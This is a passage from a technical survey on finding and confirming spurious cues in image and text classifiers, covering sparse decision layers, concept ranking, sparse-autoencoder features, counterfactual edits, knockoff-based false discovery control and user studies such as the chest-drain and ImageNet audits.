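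In the sparse version of Debiased-BERT, identity words no longer counted towards toxicity but made up 43% of the words describing the features that counted against it. The debiasing had reversed the association rather than removing it. Wong and colleagues checked this by adding "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the sparse model had classified correctly. The prediction changed to non-toxic for 74.4% of them.

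When they gave the same altered sentences to the standard Debiased-BERT, it labelled 62.2% of them non-toxic, which is good evidence that the sparse layer did not cause the fault. However, the 62.2% includes any sentences that the standard model had already labelled non-toxic before the change, so it is an upper limit on the effect. The three examples in the paper started close to the cut-off of 0.5, with scores of 0.51 or 0.52 that fell to between 0.45 and 0.49. A change of this size would let borderline comments through but would not hide an extremely abusive one.

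They also used the word lists to edit film reviews. In a sentence with a positive prediction, they replaced a word that activated a feature with one from the other end of that feature's list, such as "likable" with "irritating". This changed the prediction in 73.1% of cases with the sparse layer, compared with 52.2% with the dense one. The features on the sparse layer's shorter list were therefore more likely to affect the prediction.

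For images, people had to name the features. For each model, Wong and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of ImageNet classes in which both classes relied on the same feature. From each class they chose the three photographs that activated the feature most. Workers looked at all six, said whether they shared a pattern, described it, and judged whether it was part of the object or of its surroundings. Using two classes made the feature easier to identify, because three photographs of snorkels have many things in common, but a feature shared by snorkels and another class probably corresponds to something found in both, such as water.

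Workers recognised a shared pattern in 20% more cases with the sparse layer, and judged a smaller fraction of the patterns to be spurious. The patterns they found included a chain-link fence for the class "ballplayer" and water for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences or water into photographs of other objects, the sparse model's prediction changed to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". These examples were selected, so they don't show how often each cue matters. The workers' notion of "spurious" also excluded patterns on the object itself, so a hospital tag on a patient's skin would have counted as legitimate.

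### Tracing a single mistake to a feature

With many classes, only differences between scores matter. A feature with a weight of 3 for every class raises all the scores equally and cannot change the answer. If p is the class the network wrongly predicted and l is the correct label, the contribution of feature i to the mistake is

γᵢ = (wᵢ(p) − wᵢ(l)) · hᵢ

Suppose a network labels a photograph of a pier "suspension bridge", with a score of 5.2 against 4.8 for "pier". A feature for cables has a value of 0.5 and weights of 1.6 for the bridge and 0.4 for the pier, so γ = 0.5 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. Setting the feature to zero lowers the bridge's score to 4.4 and the pier's to 4.6, so the network correctly predicts "pier".

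Wong and colleagues found that removing a single feature, which differed from image to image, corrected more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet model's errors. Removing a feature for every image would also damage predictions that rightly depend on it.

They then tested whether people could see the cause of an error. They used the adversarially trained network, where one feature accounted for 26% of the errors, or 5,673 images. Workers saw 1,330 of these images, each with pictures of two features, and were not told the predicted or correct class. One picture showed the feature that most favoured the correct class. The other showed either the feature responsible for the mistake or a random one. Workers said the responsible feature was present in the image in 70.7% of cases, compared with 16.6% for a random feature, and judged it the better match in 60.1% of cases. Many of the errors therefore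 came from a pattern that was in the photograph, such as red tips that led the network to the wrong object. A developer can respond to such errors by collecting training examples in which the pattern and the class do not occur together.

The more features two classes shared in the sparse layer, the more often the network confused them, as with piers and suspension bridges.

### Ranking named concepts against the class weights

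In the approach so far, the reviewer has to name each feature after finding it. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, start from words instead. Their method, BEE, applies to a linear layer on top of a model such as CLIP. A class's weight vector then lies in the space that images and text share, so BEE can compare it directly with the vector for any phrase. The method has five steps:

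1. Set the weights of each class to the vector for its name, such as "fire truck", and train the layer on the labelled images. The weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the label.
2. Write captions for the training images automatically and extract keywords from them.
3. Remove keywords related to any of the classes, using a language model and a dictionary of word relations.
4. Score each remaining concept for each class.
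5. Keep the concepts at the top of each class's ranking.

If m(t) is the vector for phrase t, its score for class k is

s = w(k)·m(t) − [the smallest value of w(k′)·m(t) over all classes k′]

The first part is how much the class score rises when an image's representation moves one unit towards the phrase, so it plays the same role as the weight in a contribution. Subtracting the smallest value removes what all the classes share. If "firemen" had a value of 0.25 for fire trucks and a lowest value of 0.05 across the other classes, its final score would be 0.20. A phrase such as "photograph", with 0.24 for fire trucks and a lowest value of 0.22 elsewhere, would score 0.02. To decide how many concepts to keep, the method draws a straight line from the highest score to the lowest and cuts the list where the scores fall furthest below the line.

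For waterbirds, the concepts included water, lake, boat, pond and lifeguard. BEE examines the classifier's weights, so unlike methods that look for patterns in a classifier's errors, it does not need photographs of waterbirds on land. This helps when bird type and background are perfectly correlated in the available data.

To check the ImageNet results, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images for each prompt, with and without a concept from the list, and inspected them by hand. None of the images contained the class associated with the concept.

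| Object in the image | Added concept | Correct without it | Correct with it | Absent class predicted with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | Firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | Fire truck, 93.4% |
| Mexican hairless dog | Man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | Crossword, 36.6% |
| Bernese mountain dog | Shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | American lobster, 37.2% |

The firemen result is strong because nearly every failure went to the class that the ranking predicted. For the two dogs, more than half of the images received some other label. Part of the loss with the dogs may come from a crowded picture, and a third prompt with a harmless extra object would have shown how much. Networks that other groups trained on ImageNet were also affected, to different degrees. With firemen present, ResNet-50 recognised the peafowl in 30.1% of the images and a newer network, Swin, in 81.5%. The correlation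 therefore probably comes from the ImageNet photographs rather than from CLIP.

A highly ranked feature does not always have a large effect on predictions. On written chest X-ray reports, the method linked the phrase "chest examination" to the label "no finding". Adding the phrase to every report lowered the classifier's detection rate for abnormal reports by only 2.2 percentage points.

Another check removed every counterexample, such as waterbirds on land, from the training data, and penalised weights that favoured one class on the listed concepts. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 43.2% to 57.9%, compared with 46.6% when the penalty used random concepts. On the celebrity photographs, it rose only from 9.6% to 10.4%. The ranked concepts included cues that mattered for Waterbirds, but for the photographs they either left out the important cues or described them too loosely for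 the penalty to work.

Like the caption bottlenecks, BEE can find only cues that the captions mention. The filter is also imperfect, since the list of supposedly irrelevant concepts for offensive comments included "troll" and "hate", which many people would accept as evidence that a comment is offensive. The method also needs a classifier whose representation shares a space with text, so for any other network it examines a substitute trained on the same data.

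### Even shorter lists, and features that mix concepts

An elastic-net layer with few features per class can still use many features in total. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) report in *QPM* that, on photographs of 200 bird species, such a layer with about five features per class used 809 features, all of which would need names. Their method picks 50 features and assigns exactly five to each species, with every weight either 0 or 1. A species' score is then the sum of its five feature values, so each value is that feature's contribution.

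An optimisation procedure assigns features to classes. It rewards correlation between features and their assigned classes, penalises pairs of similar features, and gives no two classes the same set. The network then continues to train with the assignment fixed, so that each feature adapts to the classes that share it. In one example, Rottweilers and Dobermans share four features and differ only in a feature for the head. Like a concept bottleneck, this method builds a new classifier rather than checking an existing one.

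Even when a classifier uses only five features per class, those features can be unreadable. In *MonoQPM*, Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on a mixture of bird and car photographs and found single features that responded to both. One such feature's contribution to "Western Gull" was known exactly, but its name depended on whether the reader looked at the birds or the cars.

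They fixed this by grouping the images that activate a feature according to which of the network's internal units were switched on at the time. Each group became a separate concept, and each class kept only the concepts that its own images showed. Every feature that had mixed birds and cars split cleanly into the two. On ImageNet, where nobody had mixed the data on purpose, the sets of labels needed to include the right one 88% of the time shrank to 66% of their previous size. Mixed features had been raising the scores of irrelevant classes. A reviewer without such a tool can reduce the problem by naming each feature from images of the class under review as well as from the images that activate it most.

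### Short lists from sparse autoencoders

When the features come from a sparse autoencoder on the last representation, each feature's contribution to a class's score is its activation times a fixed number for that class, as in the earlier formula. The elastic net can then select a few of these features. Wesp and colleagues recovered most of the original performance with ten features, but they used scans of normal anatomy, so their result does not show whether ten would be enough to recognise a disease.

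*ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur et al., 2026) learns the link between features and classes while training the autoencoder. Alongside the dictionary, it trains a table M, which has a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly each feature is assigned to each class. The sum of the whole table is fixed, so assigning a feature to several classes leaves less weight for other pairs. The score for a class is the share of an input's active features that are assigned to it. If an image activates 40 features and 30 of them are assigned to "waterbird", the score is 0.75. The table works as a sparse linear classifier, and a reviewer can find the features for a class in that class's column.

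This makes the list easy to obtain, but the table describes the new classifier and ignores how strongly each feature is active. The training also rewards features that are specific to particular classes. If water and waterbirds nearly always occur together, this may make them more likely to merge into one feature. Stępień and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels and did not test this case.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for examining text classifiers. For each feature, the tool shows the passages that activate it, the classifier's errors on those passages, and the predicted probability of each class at different activation levels. In a news classifier, for example, one feature responded to sports statistics. These displays help users quickly find features that may drive the predictions, but they show only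 correlation, so a feature found this way may not contribute to them.

### Which inputs to read

Reviewers often start with the inputs that score highest for a class, which can hide the cue they are looking for. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, trained a network to tell squares, ovals and hearts apart in simple images. In about 60% of the training images, squares were on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. When they ranked the test images by their score for "square", the top six were all large squares, with no sign that position mattered. But among six images with scores close to zero, three were other shapes on the left.

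The contribution formula suggests why. An input with every kind of evidence for a class scores highly whichever feature the reviewer is checking, so the cue does not stand out. For inputs near the cut-off, the other evidence is weak or mixed, so a single contribution can decide the prediction. In the invented X-ray example, the drain raised the prediction from 0.40 to 0.89. The contributions are therefore worth listing separately for these inputs, where a drain or a fence is most likely to decide the result.

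## Deciding which associations are problems and confirming the classifier uses them

A reviewer with a short list of features and their contributions still has to decide whether using each suspicious association would be objectionable and check whether the classifier depends on it. Only an association that meets both conditions needs repair. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that screens résumés, whose representation may contain the applicant's gender even though its score ignores gender. A bird classifier may depend heavily on beak shape, but that doesn't need to change.

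### Sorting associations into acceptable and objectionable

*Detecting Spurious Correlations via Robust Visual Concepts* (Dammu and Shah, 2023) calls a visual feature "core" if people expect it as part of the object and "spurious" if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature spurious if it predicts the output but has no meaningful connection to the process that produced the data. Neither definition covers every problematic association. For example, a patient's sex is part of the patient, and the asthma patients in the pneumonia records really did survive more often.

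A fuller procedure asks four questions in order and stops at the first that settles the matter.

1. Does the feature reveal a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, or stand in for one? If so, the association is a problem unless the people accountable for the decision can justify it.
2. Does the link with the label exist because of how people treated the subject or recorded the input? If so, it is a problem wherever the classifier has to work before that treatment or under other recording habits.
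3. Is the feature part of the object, or a direct sign of the condition? If so, it should count.
4. The feature must then be context. Will the link hold wherever people use the classifier, and does the cue only add confidence when the object is also there? If both are true, the context is harmless. If not, it will cause errors in deployment.

The question about protected attributes comes first because a feature can pass the others and still be objectionable. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) study classifiers that detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), with the patient's sex as the misleading cue. An X-ray often shows a patient's sex plainly, and a classifier that learned to expect the condition in one sex would tend to miss it in the other. But some diseases are more common in one sex, and a doctor would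 take that into account, so whether relying on sex is a problem can depend on the diagnosis.

The chest drain is the standard example of a by-product of treatment that a classifier can rely on. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a test by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a pneumothorax classifier had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports a similar cue in a model that had to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the model's most important concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These wires are there because a doctor already suspected that the patient was ill. Whether such a cue is a problem depends on what the classifier is for. A hospital could accept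 a drain as evidence when counting past pneumothorax cases in its archive, but not when trying to find untreated patients.

Beaks and lung edges, which are part of the object or direct signs of the condition, rarely cause disagreement. Artificial images can make even features like these awkward to judge. Dammu and Shah, who also worked with generated images, count all the limbs of a three-legged gymnast as core.

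Context is harder to judge because the same cue can be harmless or harmful. Dammu and Shah found a classifier that recognised trains partly by their tracks. Tracks that make a classifier slightly more confident about a visible train do no damage, and people use context in the same way. But when Dammu and Shah collected other images that activated the same feature, some had no visible train. If a railway company used a trackside camera with this classifier, the classifier could keep reporting trains when none were there. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

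### Why the data cannot settle it

Fel and colleagues built a training set of 1,152 chest X-rays, of which 576 show both a pneumothorax and a drain and 576 show neither. Because the two always appear together, every statistic that links the image to one links it equally to the other, and the data can't show that the drain is the treatment.

Counterexamples remove only part of the ambiguity. If some patients have a chest drain but no pneumothorax, the link between the two is imperfect. But an imperfect link may still be legitimate, because real evidence has exceptions too. Some patients with a pneumothorax, for example, have no visible lung edge on the X-ray.

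Müller and Berens describe the problem with a causal diagram in which an outside factor influences both the diagnosis and the cue, and the image shows the effects of both. The cue and the diagnosis are then correlated although neither causes the other, and the correlation can weaken or reverse when the outside factor changes, for example at a hospital with different patients. The same correlation would appear if the disease produced the cue, but then the cue would be good evidence. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know how the images were produced.

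Software can narrow the search. Dammu and Shah train a small additional model for each class to predict when the classifier will be wrong, and use it to make a heat map of the features that go with correct answers. If that map differs too much from a heat map of what drove the prediction, the method marks the image as suspicious. It marked roughly 35% to 40% of the images in each test set, though many were repeats of a few associations. The developer then reviews the results, because confirming a spurious correlation takes human judgement and domain knowledge. Dammu and Shah also warn that a cue may be mistaken for a core feature if there are no counterexamples.

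Who should decide whether an association is a problem depends on the association. A radiologist knows that a drain is inserted after the diagnosis, and a technician knows why one ward's images have a tag. Whoever will run the classifier knows where the cameras will be, so they can judge whether an association with the context will still hold in deployment. Protected attributes involve law and policy, so a developer should not decide about them alone. Recording the reason for each decision, such as "the drain comes after the diagnosis", helps later users recognize when the decision no longer applies.

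### Adding the cue

Once people have agreed that an association would be a problem, they can test for reliance by changing the cue and leaving everything else as it was. The most direct version adds the cue to inputs that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a number, the spurious score, which they needed for a study of whether people can spot such faults. For a cue c and the class j that goes with it in the training data, the score is

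spurious score = P[ prediction(x with c added) = j, given that prediction(x) ≠ j ]

where x is an input without the cue. It is the share of inputs that move to the linked class when the cue appears, among those that were not there already.

In an invented example, a pneumothorax classifier receives 400 X-rays without drains and calls 320 of them healthy. Editing a drain into every image changes the classifier's answer to "pneumothorax" for 240 of those 320. The spurious score is the fraction that changed, 240/320 = 0.75. The 80 images that the classifier had already called pneumothorax don't count. As a control, someone could instead edit in a fold of clothing of about the same size. If that changes the answer for only 16 of the 320 images (5%), then nearly all of the effect comes from the drain rather than the editing.

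Adebayo and colleagues used the score to establish which of their networks relied on a cue. For the task of estimating bone age from hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital's "MGH" tag onto every image in the pre-puberty class and trained a network on the images. In other versions, the cue was a striped pattern or a blurred background. They called a network "spurious" if its score for a cue was above 0.85, and "normal" if its scores were below 0.1 for all three cues and all classes. These limits suit an experiment that needs clear cases of both, but they are poor for approving a medical device, since a score of 0.3 would mean that a tag alone changes almost a third of the eligible predictions.

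A heat map cannot replace the test. In the same experiment, Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps tended to indicate reliance on a cue even in networks whose spurious scores had ruled out that reliance.

The score has three limitations. It counts only predictions that change class, so a cue that raises every probability from 0.10 to 0.45 gets a score of 0. It also depends on how realistic the edit is, because a network may react to the sharp border of a pasted object. Finally, it measures only the effect of the cue being present, but with drains the main danger arises when they are absent.

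### Removing the cue

The reverse test addresses that danger. Suppose 200 patients have both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the classifier detects the pneumothorax in 180 of them. After someone erases the drains from the images, it detects only 72, losing 60% of its correct diagnoses even though the images still show the collapsed lung.

Erasing something from an image cleanly is harder than adding it. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a mask that follows an object's outline still reveals its shape, while a rectangle large enough to hide the outline may cover much of the image. Either way, the score might fall because the mask damaged the picture. Fel and colleagues control for this by placing a mask of equal area elsewhere in the same image. They tested the approach on a classifier they had trained to recognise chainsaws by the wood around them. Masking the wood lowered the chainsaw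 score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it.

Swapping whole images requires no masks. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) describes an audit of systems that answer yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The auditors keep the question fixed and show each system nine versions of the image: the original, two swaps with another patient, three versions with a region hidden, and three in which something else replaces the X-ray. One swap uses a patient with the same correct answer, and the other uses a patient with the opposite answer. A system that reads the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second. The audit covers 2,548 questions from one group of datasets and 1,380 from another. Tests for a cue also benefit from applying both kinds of change to the same inputs, one that should alter the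 prediction and one that should not, because using both gives more information than using either alone.

### Switching off the feature

Editing an image changes every feature that responds to the edit. To test one feature, a reviewer can change its value inside the network. Let h be an input's representation, v a direction of length 1 for the concept, and w the class weights in a linear decision layer. Deleting the concept replaces h with

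h′ = h − (h·v)·v

and changes the class score by −(w·v)(h·v). If w·v is 2 and h·v is 0.8, the score falls by 1.6.

However, zero may be an unnatural value for the feature. If images without a drain typically have a value of 0.3, a value of 0 is outside what the network was trained on. Fel and colleagues also use a shuffle, which takes the value from another input. For a résumé, deletion removes the gender value, and a shuffle replaces it with another applicant's. In the numerical example, inserting a typical drain-free value of 0.3 changes the score by 2 × (0.3 − 0.8) = −1.0. With a linear layer, the score generally stays the same under both tests only if w·v is zero.

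The test can give the wrong answer even when v detects the concept well. Suppose a representation has two values, a and b, where b is noise and a is the same noise plus 1 if the concept is present. The difference a − b detects the concept perfectly, so a separator would learn the direction (1, −1). If the classifier's score is a + b, its weights are (1, 1), and their dot product with (1, −1) is zero. The test would indicate that the classifier ignores the concept, even though adding the concept raises both a and the score by 1.

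Fel and colleagues argue that this test needs the direction in which the representation moves when the concept changes. Subtracting the average representation of images without the concept from the average of images with it gives an estimate of that direction. In the example, the estimate is (1, 0), which correctly shows an effect of 1. But the estimate also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of images, a weakness Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found in concept vectors of this type. The two sets therefore have to match in other respects. To estimate their drain direction, Fel and colleagues used 600 X-rays, 150 for each combination of drain and pneumothorax.

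Using an image edit and a feature test together helps locate a problem. If adding a drain to the image changes many predictions but switching off the "chest drain" feature changes few, the classifier probably also detects drains through other features. If switching off the feature changes many predictions but adding a drain changes few, the feature is probably misnamed and responds to something other than drains.

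### An audit of ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues carried out one of the first audits to search all 1,000 classes of ImageNet for cues that trigger a class by themselves. They started from each image's contributions to a class score. Using principal component analysis, they looked for the combinations of contributions that varied most among the training images of each class. If v is one such combination and the vector ψ(x) holds an image's contributions, the combination adds

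α(x) = (sum of the entries of v) · (v·(ψ(x) − average of ψ))

to the class score. These amounts and a constant add up exactly to the score, so a reviewer reads them in the same way as the contributions of single features. A combination can pick out a small group of images within a class. One for "hummingbird" corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in 15% of that class's training images.

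The search then went through these steps for each class:

1. Take the 128 combinations that vary most.
2. For each one, start from a plain grey image and change the pixels, within a limit, to raise α as far as possible.
3. Keep the ten combinations whose artificial images the network most confidently assigns to the class.
4. Show a person each artificial image, the five training images with the highest α, and heat maps for all of them.
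5. Mark the combination as spurious if the artificial image mostly shows something other than the object, the five photographs consistently contain that thing, and the heat maps lie mainly off the object.

The artificial images have to be recognisable, so Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained network. One researcher marked 337 combinations, taking about 45 seconds per class and about 13 hours in all. A second person rejected 15 of these, leaving 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The second person saw only what the first had marked, so this check could not find features the first had missed.

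To confirm that the cues caused errors, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the cue but not the object. They sorted nine million images from another collection by α and examined the top 625 for each selected class. Between 77 and 179 of these lacked the object, yet all four networks, three of which had ordinary training, still assigned them the class. The networks labeled graffiti "freight car", eucalyptus leaves "koala", and bees on a feeder "hummingbird", even though "bee" is an ImageNet class. They labeled fountains "fireboat" because water jets appeared more often with fireboats in the training photographs. The agreement among the networks suggests that the training photographs cause the errors.

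This standard is stricter than that of an earlier audit, Salient ImageNet, which marked 630 spurious features in 357 classes. The audit found no significant difference in accuracy between adding noise to the spurious parts of images and adding it to the objects themselves. It therefore did not establish whether the features could trigger a class.

Neuhaus and colleagues also built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. For each cue, they used AUC to measure how well a network's probability for the linked class separates these photographs from real test images of that class. An AUC of 1 means that every real image gets a higher probability than every photograph of the cue alone. Like Adebayo and colleagues, they call their measure a spurious score, but here high values are good rather than bad.

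| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet only | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k first | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k first | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L CLIP | Includes LAION-2B web images | 88.2% | 0.912 |

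Among the networks trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-L was 3.7 points more accurate than ViT-B but relied more on the cues. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes, reduced this reliance in both. ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network can learn to recognize them as objects in their own right. The reliance remained strong for some classes, such as "flagpole" and "bookshop".

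The AUC values do not show how often the cues cause errors in everyday use, because Neuhaus and colleagues chose photographs that activated the cue strongly and that at least two of their four networks had already misclassified. Their definition of harm also leaves out cues like the drain, whose absence causes the errors. A classifier might need both a drain and a lung edge to report a pneumothorax. Drains alone would then never trigger the class, and the classifier would pass the audit even though it missed every untreated patient.

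### A language model as the first judge of chest X-ray features

People spent 13 hours judging ten combinations per class, and a sparse autoencoder can produce thousands of features for a single diagnosis. Fel and colleagues tested whether a language model could do the first round of judging. They trained an autoencoder with 12,288 features on the representation of RAD-DINO, a network for chest X-rays, and kept the 120 features that best separated pneumothorax images from others in the training set where every pneumothorax patient had a drain.

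For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5, a model that accepts images as well as text, received the five X-rays that activated the feature most, with the active regions coloured in, but no statistics or drain labels. It gave the feature a short description and a score from 0 (clear evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (clearly spurious or, under one of the prompts, clearly a tube). Fel and colleagues used two prompts. In one, they explained that every pneumothorax patient in the data had a drain and asked about tubes and lines. In the other, they described spurious cues in general terms without mentioning drains. Both prompts included examples of genuine evidence, such as the edge of the collapsed lung, so the people who wrote them supplied the medical judgement.

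With a cut-off of 8, the prompt about tubes selected 24 features and the general prompt selected 38, with 18 in common. The general prompt also selected features for heart-monitor leads, text printed on the image and the black border around it, which a search for drains would have missed. Its definition of spurious should have covered every drain or tube, so either it wrongly left out 6 of the 24 tube features or the tube prompt selected features that don't represent tubes.

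The evidence that the labels were right is mostly indirect. Fel and colleagues used each prompt's selected features to separate X-rays with a strong cue from those with a weak one, and derived eight directions in the representation from the differences. They had also computed a drain direction from drain labels. When this direction is scaled to length 1, its projection onto the space spanned by the eight directions has length 0.982 for the tube prompt and 0.983 for the general one. Eight random directions in RAD-DINO's 768-dimensional representation would give about 0.10. The general prompt therefore led to the drain direction without any hint that drains were the problem.

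This result is easier to achieve than it sounds, for two reasons. Fel and colleagues sorted the same 600 X-rays they had used to compute the labelled drain direction, and they had used drain labels to choose those X-rays so that exactly half showed a drain. A team without such labels would sort a less convenient set. The overlap also measures the selected features only as a group, so it does not show how many of the 24 or 38 individual labels a radiologist would accept. Those labels are based on each feature's five strongest images, which can hide its other meanings.

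A second check used the repaired classifier. Standard training on the 1,152 X-rays gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data, so the classifier clearly depended on the drain. When Fel and colleagues trained it to ignore the directions from the language model's labels, it matched or exceeded the balanced version in several cases. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and small differences between methods mean little.

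### False alarms among thousands of features

Fel and colleagues chose their 120 features by ranking, which produces a top 120 whether or not any of them has a real link to the diagnosis. Without a correction for the number of features, a test at the usual 5% level on 12,288 features unrelated to the label would still flag about 614, and a reviewer would find plausible explanations for some of them.

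The false discovery rate is the standard measure for this problem. If S is the set of selected features and F the set of features with no real link, the rate is the expected value of

(number of features in both S and F) / max(1, number of features in S)

A limit of 0.1 means that, on average, at most a tenth of the selected features are false alarms. One way to enforce it is to use knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that serve as decoys. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a sparse autoencoder. It works as follows:

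1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features as the original has, without looking at the labels. Swapping any originals with their knockoffs must leave the overall statistical pattern unchanged.
2. Fit one sparse linear classifier to the originals and the knockoffs together.
3. For each feature j, compute Wⱼ = |weight of the original| − |weight of the knockoff|.
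4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the chosen limit.
5. Select the features with W ≥ t.

The fourth step works because a feature with no link to the label is as likely to score below its knockoff as above it. The number of large negative W values therefore estimates how many of the large positive values arose by chance. If 40 features have W ≥ 0.2 and 3 have W ≤ −0.2, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40 = 0.1, and a reviewer with a limit of 0.1 can keep all 40 features.

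Enkhbayar studied Pythia-70M, a small language model, on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The autoencoder had 32,768 features, far more than the method could handle with that many sentences, so Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active. The method selected 129 of these as related to whether a review was positive. The expected share of false alarms was limited to 10%, so about 13 of the 129 could be false alarms.

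The method does not support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 383 features are noise or spurious. Knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, so a real feature may not pass if it is weak or shares its information with several others. Enkhbayar also describes the features with strongly negative W as misleading patterns, but chance alone produces negative values, as the fourth step assumes. The 10% limit is approximate because Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs as if the activations were normally distributed, while an autoencoder sets most activations to exactly zero. The preselection could also have removed a rare cue, such as a tag on 1% of inputs, before any test.

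A feature can also be statistically significant but unimportant. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) applied knockoffs to classifiers that predict from a layer of concepts. With standard ways of learning the concepts, the method still selected more than 80% of them. Training had used the label to shape all the concepts, so nearly all had some relation to it, and the method rejects a concept only if its weight in the ideal linear model is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes small weights to zero. Someone reviewing an existing classifier can instead rank the selected features by their contributions and check the largest first.

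A chest drain would easily pass a knockoff test because it really is related to the diagnosis. The method separates real associations from accidents of sampling, but people still have to judge whether a classifier should rely on drains. Enkhbayar and Xu and colleagues use it to test associations with the true label, which are facts about the data, not the classifier. To test what a classifier uses, a reviewer can replace the labels with the classifier's predictions, since the method does not depend on where the labels come from.

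Counterfactual tests produce false alarms in the same way when a reviewer runs many of them. If a harmless edit changes 5% of predictions and a reviewer tests 100 harmless cues on 50 images each, about four cues will change six or more predictions by chance. Each of those cues gets a spurious score of at least 0.12, which puts the classifier outside the range that Adebayo and colleagues call normal. Retesting the few high-scoring cues on new images takes little work and removes most of these false alarms before anyone changes the classifier.

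## Whether people catch problems this way

A reviewer can overlook a fault even with well-named features, exact contributions and a way to confirm a suspicion. Several research groups have tested how often people notice such faults by giving them a faulty model, with or without a readable explanation, and recording their judgements. The results depend heavily on what participants already knew.

### Looking for a cue without knowing what it is

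Adebayo and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a reviewer's task. They describe an engineer who receives a trained network for grading knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They tested whether existing explanation methods would let her find out.

They trained networks for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and telling ten dog breeds apart. They trained each faulty network on images in which one class appeared with a tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background, and the spurious score confirmed that the network relied on this cue. They then recruited 200 people to assess the dog classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 were unfamiliar with machine learning.

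The researchers explicitly told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing about them. Participants saw a network's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

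| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty networks with any method, since every median rating was at least 3, the middle of the scale. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group rejected the networks, with a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation.

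TCAV looks better when compared with no explanation than it does in the rest of the table. With or without a warning, the median rating was one point lower for faulty networks than for sound ones, both for TCAV and for heat maps. The warning lowered the TCAV medians for faulty and sound networks alike by a point, so it may have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling the two apart. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. Ratings of sound networks matter as much as ratings of faulty ones, because a person who rejects every network also catches the faulty ones.

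Adebayo and colleagues also evaluated the explanations without human judges. They compared each heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. The four kinds of heat map scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on tagged hand X-rays, but between 0.13 and 0.21 on X-rays with a blurred background. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers put them on the list of concepts, but it missed the blur even when the blur was on the list.

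### Why a test of listed concepts misses an unlisted one

TCAV multiplies the gradient of a class score by a concept's direction, and someone has to collect examples of the concept to get that direction. Suppose that a bone-age network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, r for the wrist and t for the tag. At some layer, the gradient of the pre-puberty score is 2r in a sound network and 2r + 5t in a faulty one. The sensitivity to the wrist is then

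(2r)·r = 2 in the sound network

(2r + 5t)·r = 2 in the faulty network

A reviewer who tests only the wrist gets the same result for both networks, however large the tag's coefficient is. Testing the tag gives 0 for one network and 5 for the other, but only a reviewer who already suspects the tag would collect images of it.

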